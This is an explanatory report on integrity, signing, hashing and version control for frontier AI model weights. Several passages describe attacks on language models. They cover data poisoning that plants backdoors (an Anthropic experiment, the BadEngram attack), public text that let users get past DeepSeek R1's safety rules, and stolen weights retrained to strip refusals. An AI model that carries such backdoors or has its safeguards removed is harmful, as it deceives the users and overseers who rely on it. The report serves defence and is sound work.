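# Quality Assurance and Quality Control Standards for the Weights of Frontier AI Models

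## What model weights are, and what quality assurance and quality control would mean for them

Model weights, or parameters, are the numbers that an AI model learned in training and that determine how it behaves. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights by multiplication and addition through many layers, and produces a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. The program that does this arithmetic is short, and versions of it are public. The weights take months of training and a great deal of money to produce. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines without going through its maker, and any change to the weights changes the model.

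Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In other industries where a faulty or counterfeit product can do serious harm, manufacturers follow rules for quality assurance (QA), which govern how they make the product, and quality control (QC), which govern how they inspect it. "QA/QC for weights" is not an established term. Most of the relevant work is described as integrity, provenance (the record of where weights came from and what people did to them), model signing, supply-chain security or weight security. In writing about AI, "quality control" can mean something else. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, part of an industry catalogue of security measures, uses it for policies on testing, validating and monitoring AI systems in general.

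### What a weight file holds

Weights are stored on disk as long, named tables of numbers. Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing models, designed one widely used format, safetensors, and documents it in *Crate safetensors*. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each table's name, dimensions, number format and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

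Safetensors replaces an older format, pickle. Opening a pickle file can run arbitrary code, so a file of weights can carry a hostile program along with the model. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that a safetensors file cannot do this because the format has no room for executable code. However, the software that reads a safetensors file does not check the values. Hugging Face warns that they may include infinities or entries that are not numbers, so a well-formed file can still contain a ruined model.

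The size of a model's files depends on the number of weights and the space each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each occupies 2 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Published models are already about this large. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). That model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and takes up a little over 1 terabyte at one byte each (Spider's Web, *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo*, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), or about four and a half bits per parameter.

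Developers split files of this size into numbered pieces, with names such as "model-00001-of-00003.safetensors". The 2-terabyte model would take 400 files of 5 gigabytes each. A few small files come with them, including one that describes how the layers fit together and one that maps text to numbers. These files matter too, because someone who edits the text-mapping file can change what the model does without changing any weights.

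### One model from training to the servers

Training starts from random weights. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the model in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Because the run lasts weeks or months and machines fail, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, from which training can resume. For the 2-terabyte model, fifty checkpoints fill 100 terabytes. Each checkpoint is a working model, and a thief who took one from late in the run would have most of the finished model's value.

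An attacker can also alter the model at this stage without reaching the developer's storage, by planting text where the developer will collect it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports two cases. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. After that, users could get past the model's safety rules. The largest model in the experiment was about 77 times smaller than the 2-terabyte example, so applying the result to frontier models is an extrapolation, though a worrying one. The DeepSeek case shows that a lone outsider can alter a major model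 this way.

After this first training, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on smaller and more specialized material. This produces new weights, whose files may have the same names, layout and size to the byte as the old ones, so the two are easy to mix up. Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, trained it for three more weeks and then released the weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands, the preview scored 28 percent and the release 41 percent, according to Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*. Both were called Large 4, but a customer who had tested and approved the preview had learned rather little about the release.

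A different team or company often does the fine-tuning. Google's security engineers describe a typical path in which one group trains a large model, a second adapts it to a task and a third builds it into an application. The groups pass the files along through model hubs, which are online stores of models. Someone who breaks into a hub, or into any group's internal systems, can swap or edit the files. The engineers call a model an "uninspectable collection of weights". A recipient who looks at the trillion numbers in an altered file cannot tell that they have changed.

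Before deploying the model, the developer usually quantizes it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. At four bits a weight, the 2-terabyte model shrinks to roughly 500 gigabytes. Real files are somewhat larger. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes about 610 gigabytes, in part because the format stores scaling factors at higher precision. Quantization rounds the weights, so the model's behavior shifts a little and every byte of the weight data changes. How much the model degrades depends on how few bits are kept and on who does the quantizing. Outsiders have reduced Large 4 to 233 gigabytes, and Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of the resulting degradation.

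One model family can include many versions. Mistral's earlier Ministral 3 family came in three sizes, each as a base model, an instruction-following model and a reasoning model. NVIDIA, the chip maker, lists these in 18 combinations of size, variant and number format. The name "Ministral 3 14B" could therefore refer to any of six sets of files.

Finally, the developer copies the chosen files to the servers, which load them into the memory of their processors. A large service may hold hundreds of copies, and each is another place where someone could steal or change the weights. Interrupted copies, failing disks and memory errors can also corrupt them. A single flipped bit among the 2-terabyte model's 16 trillion will usually have no noticeable effect, but in the wrong position it turns a small number into an enormous one. The operator may also substitute one model for another on purpose. *Data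 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, describes services that, under heavy load, quietly send requests to a smaller model instead of failing, so users get worse answers under the same product name.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, though outsiders had broken into AI companies in other ways. Thefts may still have occurred, because copying weights leaves the original in place. The owner may not notice, and a company that does notice has reasons not to disclose it.

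### Assurance and control

ISO 9000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the standard vocabulary for quality management. Its 2015 edition defines quality assurance as the "part of quality management focused on providing confidence that quality requirements will be fulfilled" (quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Quality assurance*) and quality control as the "part of quality management focused on fulfilling quality requirements" (quoted in *Quality Control*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency). The fifth edition, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), revised some definitions in May 2026 but still lists the two as separate concepts.

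The definitions sound almost alike, and many people use the terms interchangeably. *Quality Assurance vs Quality Control*, from ASQ, a professional society for quality managers, explains that in practice assurance concerns how a product is made, while control is closer to inspecting the product itself.

Drug manufacturers use both quality control and quality assurance. For quality control, the US rule in eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution* requires a laboratory to determine before release that each batch meets its specification, including the identity and strength of every active ingredient. The manufacturer must reject a batch that fails. But testing a tablet destroys it, and the FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. The agency concludes that testing alone cannot ensure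 quality, so it also requires quality assurance by regulating equipment, raw materials, procedures and staff training. A drug made in breach of these rules is legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the tablets.

Unlike tablets, weights can be inspected completely, and without destroying anything, to confirm that they are the approved files. A computer can read all 2 terabytes and reduce each file to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. Checking whether the approved model is any good still requires sampling, as with the 100 tablets, and the sample is less reliable. Testers can try a million inputs, but the possible inputs are too many to count, and a model with a backdoor behaves normally on all of them except the attacker's trigger. A drug sampler can assume that defective tablets were not designed to escape detection, but a model tester cannot assume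 this about a backdoor.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that inspecting weights cannot verify their integrity, and relies instead on testing the model's behavior, signing its files and recording its provenance. Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, count the search for malicious patterns inside the weights among their defenses, though they judge that all their defenses remain significantly underdeveloped. On either view, much depends on assurance, which covers who could write to the storage, what data went in and who approved which version.

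Existing AI standards have the same emphasis, though for a less considered reason. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization, sets requirements for procedures and governance. MLCommons (2026), an industry association that builds AI benchmarks, points out that the standard does not specify the measurements that would show a given model to be within acceptable limits. MLCommons had an interest in finding this gap because it was announcing its own program to fill it, but the description is fair. A company can comply with the standard on paper without having any numerical threshold that its model must meet.

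### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. For weights, confidentiality means that only authorized people can obtain them, integrity means that nobody has altered them without authorization, and availability means that they are accessible and working when needed. These aims can conflict. For example, extra copies of the 2-terabyte model protect against a failed disk but give a thief more places to steal it from.

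Confidentiality protects a model's safeguards as well as the developer's investment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many of these safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, are often in the weights themselves. A thief could remove them with further training and distribute the unrestricted model. Confidentiality doesn't apply to the published weights of an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Integrity still matters for these models, because a company that downloads Mistral Large 4 wants to know that it has received Mistral's unaltered files.

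Banerjee and Aarne judge that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Companies lose revenue and customers when they have outages, so they maintain availability without being told to. This argument is weaker for a silent switch to a smaller model, which customers may not notice. Confidentiality has had growing attention since RAND, a US research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which contains a threat model and a graded scale of protection. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance.

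In a hypothetical case set in 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a widely used coding agent. The developer finds out nine months later, and by then all software updated with the agent's help is suspect. If the model had been stolen instead, it would have been a disaster for the company, but its customers would still have had a sound product.

Banerjee and Aarne base this judgment on their reading of the field, not on a count of funding or papers, and some work on integrity does exist. In April 2025 Google, with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a library for signing models, which lets users verify that their files are exactly those the developer made. The library protects only against changes made after signing, and Google says the training infrastructure must itself be trustworthy. The two researchers use "integrity" more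 broadly, to include the training data and the systems around the model. Signing doesn't protect against poisoned data, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model that already contains a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne's complaint is strongest for the problems that signing doesn't address.

### A baseline commitment

Governments and developers disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, whether anyone should slow their development, and whether companies should publish weights at all. A baseline commitment is a minimum they could accept before settling these disagreements. A developer that made one would commit to knowing exactly which weights it has, recording how they were produced, protecting them from theft and tampering, running only the version it approved, and testing that version in a stated way. It could do this without agreeing with anyone on how capable a model may become.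 The FDA similarly describes its manufacturing rules as minimum requirements that many companies exceed, but it also has inspectors and can ask a court to let it seize a product. A commitment among AI developers or governments might start without inspectors or a way to seek seizure, and would then need wording precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a developer had kept it.

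## Identifying a model exactly: hashes, manifests and signatures

A developer that promises to run only the version it approved needs an exact way to identify that version. Names are not exact enough, since Mistral has two different models called Large 4. Engineers therefore compute an identifier from the contents of the model's files. Anyone who later receives the files can repeat the computation and compare the results.

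### Hashing the files

A hash function reads a file of any length and produces a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a US government standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. For example, a file containing only the character 0, stored as the eight bits 00110000, has a SHA-256 hash that begins 5feceb66. Flipping the last bit gives 00110001, the character 1, whose hash begins 6b86b273. The other 56 digits show no pattern linking the two hashes. Flipping one bit in a 5-gigabyte file has the same effect on its hash.

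An attacker could pass off an altered file only if it had the same hash as the original. Finding such a file by guessing would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. The hash reveals nothing usable about the file's contents, so a developer could give a regulator the 64-digit hash of a secret model today, and an inspector could check the files on the developer's servers against it a year later.

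A model has many files, so the next step is a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. Suppose a toy model has two files, one holding the character 0 and the other holding 2. Their hashes in the manifest begin 5feceb66 and d4735e3a. If someone changes the 0 to a 1, the first hash no longer matches and the second still does, so the owner knows which file to replace. Hashing the manifest itself gives a single root hash for the whole model. For the 2-terabyte model, a program can cut each of the 400 files into 1-gigabyte parts and hash those separately. This gives 2,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 64 kilobytes in total.

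A program that hashes the 2-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Because the parts are independent, many processors can share the work. If 400 processors each take one file, they finish in 2.5 seconds, provided that the storage can deliver a combined 800 gigabytes a second. This is easy if the files are already spread over hundreds of machines, but hard if they are all on one. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, timed an early version of its model-signing tool on a 14-gigabyte model, running each test once. The table scales those timings up to 2 terabytes.

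| Set-up | Speed | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Small machine with 2 virtual processors (Sigstore) | 0.11 GB/s | about 5 hours |
| Large machine, one part after another (Sigstore) | 1.15 GB/s | 29 minutes |
| One fast process (assumed) | 2 GB/s | 17 minutes |
| Large machine, 48 virtual processors in parallel (Sigstore) | 6.7 GB/s | 5 minutes |
| 400 processors, one file each (assumed) | 800 GB/s | 2.5 seconds |

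About a second of each measured run was fixed overhead, so the five-minute figure is probably too high. For comparison, copying the model over a 10-gigabit network link takes about 27 minutes. Hashing is fast enough that a developer can't reasonably skip it to save time.

### Signing the manifest and checking it

A matching hash shows that two sets of files are the same, but not where either set came from. An attacker who can replace the weights on a download site can usually also replace a hash printed next to them. Digital signatures deal with this problem. The publisher holds two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the manifest. It gives out the public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to make one.

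A careful recipient of the 2-terabyte model would then go through these steps:

1. Decide whose signature to accept, and obtain that party's public key from somewhere trustworthy.
2. Check the signature on the manifest. If the check fails, someone has changed the list or signed it with a different key.
3. Hash the files on the recipient's own disk and compare each result with the manifest.
4. Load the model only if every entry matches.

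The recipient should check the signature immediately before using the files, because someone could swap them after an earlier check. Two people who check the same files against the same public key will get the same answer. Few other tests of an AI model are this repeatable, which makes signature checking a good candidate for a written requirement.

### The OpenSSF specification

Software companies have signed their programs for decades, but until recently there was no common way to sign a folder of several hundred very large files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a signing library from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, and pointed out that nothing on public model hubs showed that an uploaded model matched what its makers had trained. In June 2025 a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, turned the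 library's signature format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file stored alongside the model. It contains the manifest, room for optional notes, and a signature that covers the entire manifest. The model's files are unchanged, so the method works for any file format. The notes field is mostly for later use. *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), the documentation for the October 2025 version of the library, mentions a plan to put a model's descriptive documentation in that field. It still classes the software as alpha.

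The specification allows several ways of linking a key to its owner. A publisher can distribute a bare public key, but recipients must then check for themselves that it belongs to the publisher. It can also use a certificate, a document in which an authority that recipients already trust confirms that a key belongs to a named organization. A publisher can also issue its own certificate, but then no outside authority has confirmed that the key belongs to it.

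Sigstore lets developers sign models without keeping a key. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the program that trains the model proves its identity through a login service, such as those of Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate tied to that identity, valid only long enough to sign one model. Recipients check for a named identity, such as a particular company's automated training job. Google recommends this method as the default, partly because developers have no long-lived secrets to guard or replace.

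Sigstore also enters each signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can delete entries. The publisher supplies a proof that the entry is in the log, which recipients can check even after the certificate has expired. If an insider signs an unauthorized model in the company's name, the signature appears in the log, but someone has to look for it. Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity, and as of October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this automatically.

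Google's claim that the log also ensures that every user gets the same model is a little too strong. A publisher could sign two versions and give each to a different customer. Both versions would appear in the log, but the customers would discover the difference only by comparing their copies. Developers of closed models may also hesitate to use a public log, since each entry shows when they signed something and under which identity. The library lets them run a private log, but they then lose outside scrutiny.

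NVIDIA adopted the specification earliest and most fully. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub signed each model during upload under the uploader's account identity, with no extra work for authors. IBM signs its Granite models under a company identity but calls the feature experimental and warns it may change. PyPI (2026), the main online catalogue of Python software, lists a version of the signing software that Red Hat packaged in April 2026 as a technology preview. Much of this adoption is still provisional, and all of these cases involve models that people download. A developer could sign its internal checkpoints with the same tools, but outsiders would have no way of knowing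 whether it did.

### When to sign and when to check

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the most detailed advice on how to use signatures. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends OMS, which is unsurprising because the editors include people from Google and NVIDIA who worked on or adopted OMS. CoSAI judges that several existing signing systems scale badly to large models, and that others are complex to implement or tie the user to one cloud provider.

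CoSAI wants producers to sign a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. If they sign only at publication, the signature will cover any changes someone inside the company may have made after training. NVIDIA, which CoSAI presents as a success story, signs its models just before publishing them. By CoSAI's reasoning, those signatures don't protect against earlier changes.

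Every derived model needs its own signature. The signature on the 2-terabyte model, for example, can't authenticate a quantized version. Outsiders made the 233-gigabyte version of Mistral Large 4, so they would have to sign it, and downloaders would have to decide whether to trust them.

CoSAI asks users to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it from disk into memory. They should check the signer's identity against a written policy before checking the files. The policy can also include other rules, such as a ban on the pickle format, which can carry hostile code. Model hubs should run their own checks on upload and may reject packages that contain files not listed in the manifest.

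CoSAI also wants producers to sign statements about their models. A producer could sign a statement that it made a model by a certain process from certain inputs, which requires a record of training, or that the model reached a certain score on a named test. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, but it shows which company made it. Buyers who discover that a statement was false can trust the company less afterwards. This penalty is weaker for the few frontier developers than in a market with many suppliers, because their customers may have no alternative.

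### Which files the manifest has to list

The verification steps protect only the files listed in the manifest. The small files that come with the weights also change what the model does, though developers might be tempted to leave them out because the weights are large and valuable. These small files include the configuration file and the file for the tokenizer, which maps text to numbers. Some models come with their own loading code, which runs on the user's machine with the user's access permissions. There may also be a template that wraps each user's message in extra text before the model receives it.

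Newer models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next add another item to the manifest, because they store part of what they learned in a built-in memory separate from their other weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by altering about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters, in an attack called BadEngram. In a separate test, they confined the backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If a developer stored such a memory in its own file and left that file off the manifest, a model with an altered memory would pass every check.

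The OMS library lets the signer choose which files to include. Sigstore's *model_signing* gives an example in which the signer leaves out a README file, which is harmless, but the same option would let a signer leave out the tokenizer. Files that someone adds later are another risk. A folder may hold the same weights in two formats, and if the manifest covers only one, a program may load the other. A good rule would require the manifest to list every file that the loading software opens. An assessor could test this by recording which files the software reads while starting the model and comparing them with the manifest.

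### Open-weight models

Anyone may copy, change and repost an open-weight model, so people often download it from someone other than its maker. Verifying a signature shows them who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but the publisher may not be the maker. For example, NVIDIA illustrates its signing program with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in its catalog, which users verify against NVIDIA's certificate. The check shows that they have the files NVIDIA published, but they rely on NVIDIA for the claim that those files are what Meta made.

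NVIDIA's instructions also have users download the model, the signature and the certificate from the same catalog. The signature then protects users against tampering in transit or in someone else's copy of the files. But an attacker who controlled the catalog could replace all three undetected, unless the user had kept an earlier copy of the certificate or could trace it to an authority outside the catalog. NVIDIA advises users to check the hash of the verification tool before installing it, because an attacker could distribute a fake tool that approves everything.

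In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. Microsoft announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security, the guidance tells companies to establish a model's provenance before testing its behavior. The two firms reason that no amount of behavioral testing shows what a file is. A test result applies only to the exact files tested, so a company that tests a model before identifying its files may not know which model the results describe.

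If a model has no signature, the guidance tells companies to record its integrity as an open risk. This is sensible for now, because a ban on unsigned models would rule out many useful ones. Many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Recording the risk makes somebody responsible for it but doesn't verify the model. The company can also compare the files with hashes from the maker's own site, and hash its own copy on receipt so that it can at least detect later changes.

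Hashes can't identify a modified model that someone presents as original, which is another common problem. A fine-tuned copy's hashes differ from its parent's as completely as an unrelated model's would. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, looks for similarities between models instead. It first compares the two models' descriptions of their architecture. If those are ambiguous, it compares the weights, including the geometric relationships among the numbers that represent words, which largely survive fine-tuning. The result is evidence of common ancestry, but it can't show that a particular copy is unaltered, so it supplements a signature rather than replacing it.

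Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, so its choices matter more than those of any other hub. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy it for $12.93 billion. If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA, which has the most complete signing program, would own the hub and could sign uploads by default, as Kaggle did in its experiment.

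### How signatures fail

An attacker who steals a private key can sign anything in its owner's name, and the signatures will pass every check. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the same limit for keys built into chips, where a valid signature looks identical whether it came from the rightful device or from an attacker who extracted the key. Publishers can keep a signing key in a dedicated hardware device, which the OMS library supports. This makes the key harder to copy, though an intruder on the connected computer may still be able to use the device to sign files. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave little to steal, but the publisher's login account becomes the target instead. A public log is most useful after a theft, when its dated entries help the owner separate signatures made before the break-in from those made after.

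Perhaps much more often, nobody checks the signature. NGC shows a "Signed" badge beside its models, but seeing the badge and downloading the files doesn't verify them. Even a user who runs the verification tool has to specify whose signature to accept. The library rightly has no default, since an attacker can always produce a valid signature under their own name. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* warns that signer and verifier should use the same configuration. If one skips a file that the other includes, a genuine model may fail, and staff who see enough false alarms will learn to ignore real ones. Automatic checks are more dependable than instructions to users. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes one that Sigstore built for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs on clusters of servers.

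Finally, a company can properly sign a bad model. CoSAI states that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It cites the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, as an example of leaked signing keys, but the attack is a better example of a bad product being properly signed. Intruders added malicious code to the company's software through its build system, and SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key and sent it to customers. A developer that unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would also sign and release it. The signature would still have some use once the problem was discovered, because customers could compare the hash of the bad model with the hashes of the models on their own servers and find the copies to remove.

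## Version control: recording how weights were made, changed and approved

To undo the damage from a bad model, a company has to remove every copy and also know which data and earlier weights went into the model, what else it has made from them, and which older version is safe to go back to. A hash contains none of this information. Software companies look it up in a version control system, and AI developers need something similar for weights.

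### Why software version control does not carry over

Programmers keep their code in a system such as Git. Each time someone submits a change, Git stores the new version with its author's name and a link to the previous version. A colleague reads the changed lines and accepts or rejects them. The team can restore any earlier version, and it can delete the finished program because the code is enough to build it again. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes the work of Debian and some other software projects on reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same code and tools gets a program identical to the last bit. An outsider can then check that nobody added anything to the program during the build.

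Developers can usefully track their training code in Git, but not their weights. Training adjusts almost every weight at every step, so a run of 100,000 steps produces 100,000 versions, none written by a person. A computer can easily list the differences between two versions, but a reviewer who saw that one weight went from 0.3127 to 0.3131, and that a trillion others moved by similar amounts, would have no idea whether the model had become better at French or acquired a backdoor.

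A developer usually cannot get the same weights back by repeating a training run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. During training, thousands of processors combine their results in an order that can depend on which finishes first. Each step starts from the weights of the previous step, so a difference in the last digit spreads through later steps.

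According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the manual for a widely used training library, using the same random seeds does not guarantee the same results on a different release of the software or type of machine. For some operations, the library may time several algorithms and pick the fastest, so a brief slowdown can change which one it picks, even on the same machine. Developers can make the library use repeatable operations, but these are often slower.

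*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* argues that engineers can overcome these obstacles, and cites researchers who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, one of them commercial. It concedes that, at 2026 prices, nobody could sensibly demand a fully reproducible trillion-parameter model from most developers. An outsider would have to pay to repeat the training run to confirm that certain data produced certain weights. Developers therefore have to record their work as they do it.

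### What a version record holds

A version record is an entry for one saved set of weights. It should give the hash of those weights and the hash of the parent checkpoint the developer started from. It should identify the training data, code and settings, such as the random seeds and the size of the adjustments at each step, and list the test results and the people who approved the version. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adds the versions of the supporting software, the type of processor, and the start and end times of the run. It proposes signing these details and tying them to the hash of the weights, so that nobody could attach a good record to a different model.

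In the example below, a developer trains the 2-terabyte model, fine-tunes it twice and quantizes both results. The four-digit hashes are placeholders.

| Version | Hash | Parent's hash | What the developer did | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3fa1 | none | Trained from random weights on web text and code | 2 TB |
| B | 9c40 | 3fa1 | Fine-tuned A on instruction set 1 | 2 TB |
| C | e27b | 9c40 | Quantized B to 4 bits | about 500 GB |
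| D | 51d8 | 9c40 | Fine-tuned B on instruction set 2 | 2 TB |
| E | 07b6 | 51d8 | Quantized D to 4 bits | about 500 GB |

Suppose customers are using version E when someone discovers poisoned text in instruction set 2. The records show that D and E learned from it and C did not, so the developer can return to C. If the poison is in instruction set 1, every version except A is suspect and the developer has to start again from A. Without the parent links, staff would have to work this out from memory and file dates.

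The links also protect the records, because each record can include a hash of its parent's whole record, much as Git does with code. If someone later edits the list of data for A, the hash of A's record changes and no longer matches the hash stored in B's record. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite and re-sign every later record. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and ranks it as the second of three maturity stages, after plain signing. The chain can extend across companies, because a customer that fine-tunes a downloaded model can copy the details it has verified into the new model's record.

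Some fine-tuning leaves the parent untouched and stores the changes in a small extra file, called an adapter, which the software combines with the parent when it runs the model. The record then needs the hashes of both files.

### Which checkpoints to keep

Banerjee and Aarne write that a comprehensive audit trail requires a snapshot at each training step. Each snapshot might hold the weights before and after the step, the gradients (the directions in which the step pushed the weights), the internal state of the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights), the settings, the random seeds, the model's error and the batch of training data. For the 2-terabyte model, saving the weights alone at 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes, or 10,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Gradients add 2 terabytes a step, and a common type of optimizer adds another 4 because it keeps two numbers for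 every weight. This brings the total to 800 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect major storage bottlenecks and call for research into a method that scales.

Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps takes 200 terabytes, or ten of those drives. Developers also need the optimizer's numbers to resume training, which brings the total to 600 terabytes. That much storage is affordable, and checkpoints this frequent are enough to expose clumsy tampering. Banerjee and Aarne point out that setting weights to zero or adding random noise makes the model's error jump, which staff can see by comparing it with the errors logged at earlier checkpoints. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it in. To counter this, they propose signing the checkpoints and verifying them at each stage of development.

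The weights keep changing between checkpoints, so there is no stable hash to check them against. A developer could still record a hash after every training step. For a run of 100,000 steps, the hashes would take up 3.2 megabytes at 32 bytes each. If 400 processors can hash the model in 2.5 seconds, the hashing would add just under three days to a run of several months. Recording hashes would not expose an intruder at the time, but it would allow a later audit if the training were repeatable. An auditor could load the checkpoint from step 40,000, repeat the next 1,000 steps with the recorded data, and compare the hashes. This would take 1 percent of the compute used in the original run.

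*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* suggests partial rebuilds of this kind. They work better against a dishonest developer than against an intruder. An auditor who repeated five of the 100 stretches between checkpoints, chosen at random, would have about a 97 percent chance of catching a developer who had invented half of them, but only a 5 percent chance of finding an intruder's interference in a single stretch.

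Developers also have to decide how long to keep checkpoints. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the developer took nine months to discover the poisoned coding agent. A developer that deleted old checkpoints after six months would have had no clean version to go back to. But extra copies give thieves more to target, so old checkpoints are better kept offline.

### Approval and rollback

Under change control, specific people must first approve any change to a product in use. For weights, Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorize each deployment, and an independent check that the deployed model matches an authorized checkpoint. A log should record who gave approval, what testing was done and how the model was meant to behave.

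With this rule, one corrupt employee or one stolen account is no longer enough to replace the model. But the second person has a harder job than a programmer who reviews code, because they can't read the change itself. They have to check other evidence, such as whether the parent was approved, whether the data came from the approved collection, and whether the hash in the test report matches the one in the release request. A program can make most of these comparisons, which leaves people to judge whether the test results are good enough.

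Tan and colleagues propose such a program, which they call a promotion gate. It examines a model before anyone can use it in training or deployment, then allows, blocks or quarantines it. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no identified signer and is in a format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists possible fixes, such as obtaining a signature or repackaging the files in a safe format. The 2026 work is a position paper with no results, but Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often staff grant exceptions to the gate's rules.

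Exceptions are the weak point of any such gate. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. A developer will sometimes need an emergency override, but each use should be recorded in a log that the person who used it can't edit.

The developer also has to be able to undo a release, which requires the old weights, the settings and software that ran them, and enough free machines to load them. Because the signature on an old version stays valid, an intruder could reinstall a withdrawn model and its files would pass every signature check. The version records should therefore mark withdrawn versions, and the gate should reject them. If the developer approves a fallback version in advance, staff can switch to it quickly without skipping the approval.

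### Tying test results to a hash

A safety evaluation supports a release only if the testers evaluated the weights in that release. In the example above, suppose they evaluate version B and the developer ships version C, which is B quantized to four bits. If the report lists the tested model only as "the instruction model", it appears to cover both versions. If it gives the hash 9c40 instead, readers can see that it does not apply to version C, whose hash is e27b.

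Versions of a model stored at different levels of precision can perform very differently. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on a standard multiple-choice exam. A 4-bit version answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly, and a 16-bit version 58.9 percent. The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so quantization may not explain the whole gap. On a test of toxic answers, the versions scored about the same, 2.4 and 2.6 percent, but it was necessary to test both to know this.

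Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that proves which model produced a test result. The developer and the tester load the weights and the test into a protected area of a processor, where neither can interfere. Software there hashes the weights, the test program and the questions, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes. It can also quantize a model inside the protected area and sign a statement that links the new hash to the old one.

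The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from running the model on general-purpose processors, and the researchers think suitable graphics processors could cut the overhead to about five times. They also suggest that a developer could test the quantized model and deploy the full one, treating the result as a valid approximation. The exam scores they report are a reason not to do this, at least for a model near a threshold.

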